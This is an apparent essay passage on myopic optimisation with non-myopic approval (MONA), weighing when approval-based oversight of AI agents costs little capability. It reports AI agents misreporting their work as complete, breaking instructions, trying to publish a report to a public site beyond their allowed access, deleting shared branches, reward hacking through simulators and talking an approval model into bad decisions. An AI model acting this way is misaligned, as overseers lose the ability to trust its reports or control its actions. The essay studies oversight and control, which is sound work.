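These requests mostly concern whether a command is safe, so they measure how often users veto an action, not how they would rank alternatives. Users are much more critical of the agent's direction and reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns and objected after about 46% of them. Only 59% of all agent-written code survived into the developers' saved versions.

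Most of these objections came after the work rather than as advance vetoes, but they suggest that developers often know something the agent doesn't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns that developers had complained about. In 38% the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. An evaluator who caught such steps beforehand would improve the work. However, neither study counts how often a developer rejected an idea better than their own.

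The condition applies only to familiar work, and the evaluator needs accurate information about that work. In 23% of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its work, for example by calling an unfinished task complete. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became less common over time, but false reports made up a growing share of them. A developer who believes a false report may misrank the next step even in a routine project.

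### Diminishing returns

The restriction also costs little if progress never has to reverse and each addition helps less as the collection grows. Suppose $f(A)$ is the value of a set $A$ of chosen items. Returns diminish if, whenever $B$ contains everything in $A$ and the new item $e$ is in neither,

$$f(A\cup\{e\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(B\cup\{e\})-f(B)$$

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) uses the example of sensors that monitor an area. A new sensor adds less when other sensors already cover part of its range, but it never reduces the area covered. For problems like this, George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that adding the most valuable item at each step achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set of the same size.

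Suppose someone has two sensors and three possible locations:

| Location | Rooms covered |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 |

An evaluator who looks one step ahead picks A, which covers four rooms. Adding B or C then covers one more, for a total of five. The best pair, B and C, covers all six, so choosing step by step achieves 83% of the best total.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose the best $k$ items are worth $V$ together and the items chosen so far are worth $v$. Adding the best items would raise the total to at least $V$. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least $V-v$, so at least one of them adds $(V-v)/k$ or more. Each choice therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. With two sensors, each choice at least halves the gap, so at most a quarter of $V$ remains and the guarantee is 75%. As $k$ grows, the guarantee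 falls towards 63%.

Even with an imperfect evaluator, the same argument guarantees about 59% if each choice gains at least 90% as much as the best one available. The evaluator doesn't need foresight either, because the immediate gain is enough to rank the items. Farquhar and colleagues note that some tasks need no approval reward because a short-sighted agent already does well on them.

A loss of 37% would be large, but it is the worst case. Golovin and Krause add that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better result for such problems in general. An unrestricted agent might therefore also fall short of the best set.

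They also extended the theorem to decisions that depend on what has happened so far, such as placing one sensor and seeing whether it works before placing the next. The 63% guarantee then holds for the expected total, provided the expected gain from an item never grows as more observations come in. A related result shows that in medical diagnosis, repeatedly choosing the test expected to rule out the most possible illnesses is close to optimal. Because tests don't cure anyone, an evaluator would approve them only if they counted information as progress.

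The guarantee fails when items are valuable only in combination, like the two mutations in Avida that raised fitness eightfold together but each lowered it alone. Golovin and Krause prove that without diminishing returns, even an approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. Some problems only partly follow diminishing returns. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) measures how closely a problem does so and uses this to prove guarantees for a wider class of problems, including some that involve choosing which features of the data to measure.

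### Checkable results

If a reliable test can check the finished result, nobody needs to evaluate each step of the search. The agent can work on an isolated computer, and the evaluator can count the whole search as one step. AlphaDev's odd-looking sorting program could pass this way, as could a proof in Lean.

Some companies already work roughly like this. Anthropic describes agents at Nuro that run overnight, try to improve scores on a set of measurements, and have finished code ready for engineers to review in the morning. The engineers can reject the code, but they don't have to approve every idea that failed overnight.

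The test has to cover everything that matters about the result. Baumann and colleagues scanned developers' code for security weaknesses. Where an AI agent had written more than 99% of the code, they found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a program can pass tests of what it does and still be easy to attack.

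The isolation also has to work. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but an evaluator who looked only at the finished report would have seen the problem too late.

### Speed and scale

An agent can be very useful without having ideas that people lack. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained on approval could work faster and at a larger scale than people can, which might make new strategies possible. For example, it could compare every invoice a large company has received with the matching contract. Accountants would approve each comparison, but even a team of them wouldn't have time to make them all.

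The same team wouldn't have time to approve them all either. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this is the more central difficulty in supervising AI. A person could understand any one action after enough study but doesn't have time to study every action that closely. At one minute each, 10,000 actions would take 167 hours to review, more than four working weeks. Reviewers' attention also fades. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

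Training an agent on approval takes far fewer judgements than approving every action it takes in use. An evaluator who rated 1% of the 10,000 actions and spent an hour on each would finish in 100 hours. The essay suggests that a few time-consuming judgements may be the better choice if larger models learn more from each one. After training, the agent wouldn't have to wait for approval, but nobody would be there to veto a bad step, so the evaluator would be relying on the agent having learned the right lesson.

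Experienced users of Claude Code seem to let the agent act and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This approach saves time, but it is safe only if users can undo whatever happened before they stepped in.

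### Cheap trials

An evaluator can approve a trial they expect to fail, such as a $300 attempt on an open Erdős problem. They only have to judge its cost, its rough odds of success and whether it could do lasting harm.

Having an evaluator review only irreversible actions works well in software because developers keep earlier versions of their files and can restore them. Auto mode therefore lets the agent edit files within a project without a check. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Tang and colleagues similarly found that 90.5% of breakdowns took up developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. That figure is approximate because the model that graded severity matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time.

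MONA can allow trials, but the reward for proposing one must not depend on the trial's result. The evaluator has to value the trial in advance for what it might reveal, much as a doctor values a diagnostic test. The evaluator can then use the result to judge the next step.

Agents sometimes misjudge what they can undo. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Trials that do little damage individually can also add up. For example, sending a thousand test emails to customers could ruin a company's reputation.

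### Getting more good steps approved

If a task meets none of these conditions, the developer can still try to help the evaluator recognise more good steps. The simplest way is to make the steps larger. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or feedback from the world that it could react to, so fifty actions that the agent commits to in advance count as one step. They suspect that fifty actions with feedback in between are harder to evaluate, because the agent could respond to each result in many ways, although a very long single step is also hard to evaluate.

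People seem to engage with larger units of work. They reject 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for single requests. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a finished plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though such actions make up only 0.1% of all actions. The higher rejection rate suggests that users read plans, though it doesn't prove that they judge them well.

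A developer can also keep the steps small and let the agent look ahead over several of them. Farquhar and colleagues give a version of MONA in which the agent at step $t$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r^{I}(s_j,a_j)\right]+r^{A}(s_{t+M+1},a_{t+M+1})$$

The agent counts its own immediate rewards up to step $t+M$, and the evaluator's forecast covers everything after that. A larger $M$ makes both useful setbacks and reward hacks easier to find, as in the camera task. Later rewards can still have some indirect influence, because they affect how the agent will act at the steps in between.

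Explanations can help the evaluator approve a good step, but the agent can also use them to get a bad one approved. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the model that approves its actions, so that the agent can't talk that model into a bad decision. When the developers left those messages in, along with the results of the agent's actions, the model did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post suggests having AI models argue for and against each step before a human judge. The judge would prefer several clear steps to one leap they couldn't follow, even if the leap was correct. This would probably slow the agent down more than it would limit what the agent could eventually achieve.

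Forecasts from a research team or a prediction market may take weeks, but the developer can collect them for recorded steps and train on them later, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

### Six ways to build the approval signal

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table shows how each would work for an agent that runs an online shop and proposes to cut a price.

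| Source of approval | What the evaluator does | Safety given up |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own plan | Asks whether the cut would help if they ran the shop themselves from then on | Very little, though the agent can still make a bad cut look good |
| The evaluator's forecast for the agent | Predicts how useful the cut will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next | The evaluator may approve part of a plan they couldn't carry out |
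| A stronger forecaster | Asks a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to pay and not mention it |
| A simulation that the evaluator finishes | Runs a simulated shop after the cut and counts the profit | The agent can steer the evaluator into completing a hack by accident |
| A simulation that the agent finishes | Lets the agent run the simulated shop and counts the profit | Nearly all, since any hack that works in the simulator pays |
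| A full replay | Lets the agent run the real shop and counts the profit | All of it, since this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the first three rows, approval depends on someone's opinion of the price cut. In the last three, it depends on how much profit follows, so the agent can earn approval for a cut that nobody understands. This lets more good plans through, but also more hacks. When the agent finishes the simulation, the only protection left is against hacks that use something the simulator leaves out, such as a fault in the real payment system.

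Farquhar and colleagues expect the evaluator's forecast for the agent to be the right choice in many cases. Nobody has yet compared all six options on a realistic task.

### Projects that meet none of the conditions

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of reorganising its health service over fifteen years. The officials who approve its steps have never done anything similar, so they may rank the steps badly. A useful reform might lengthen waiting times before it shortens them. Even at the end, no test could establish whether another plan would have worked better. The government wants the system more for its insight than its speed. Closing a hospital as a trial would be hard to reverse, because the staff will have found other jobs. Long diplomatic negotiations and large changes to an ecosystem have most of the same problems.

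Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is most valuable for this same kind of work. They recommend it when people can't measure outcomes well and don't trust themselves to judge the agent's steps. The restriction may therefore reduce capability most in the same projects where an unrestricted agent could do the most harm.

An agent's success in mathematics or programming is a poor reason to exempt it from approval in such a project. Roughly nine in ten of OpenAI's attempts on about 4,000 open problems failed, without doing any damage. A government that carried out 4,000 of an agent's plans, and learned only afterwards which few hundred were good, would have to live with the effects of the rest. An unreliable source of proofs can be useful because checking removes the failures, but without a check people have to rely on the source itself.

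A check also covers only the claim that someone wrote down. A proof could show that a scheduling program never books two patients into the same operating theatre at once, but not that the hospital should close its other theatre. The agent could still write the program in isolation, by any method, and the officials could test it on past admissions. Putting it into use would need their separate approval, perhaps for one hospital at first.
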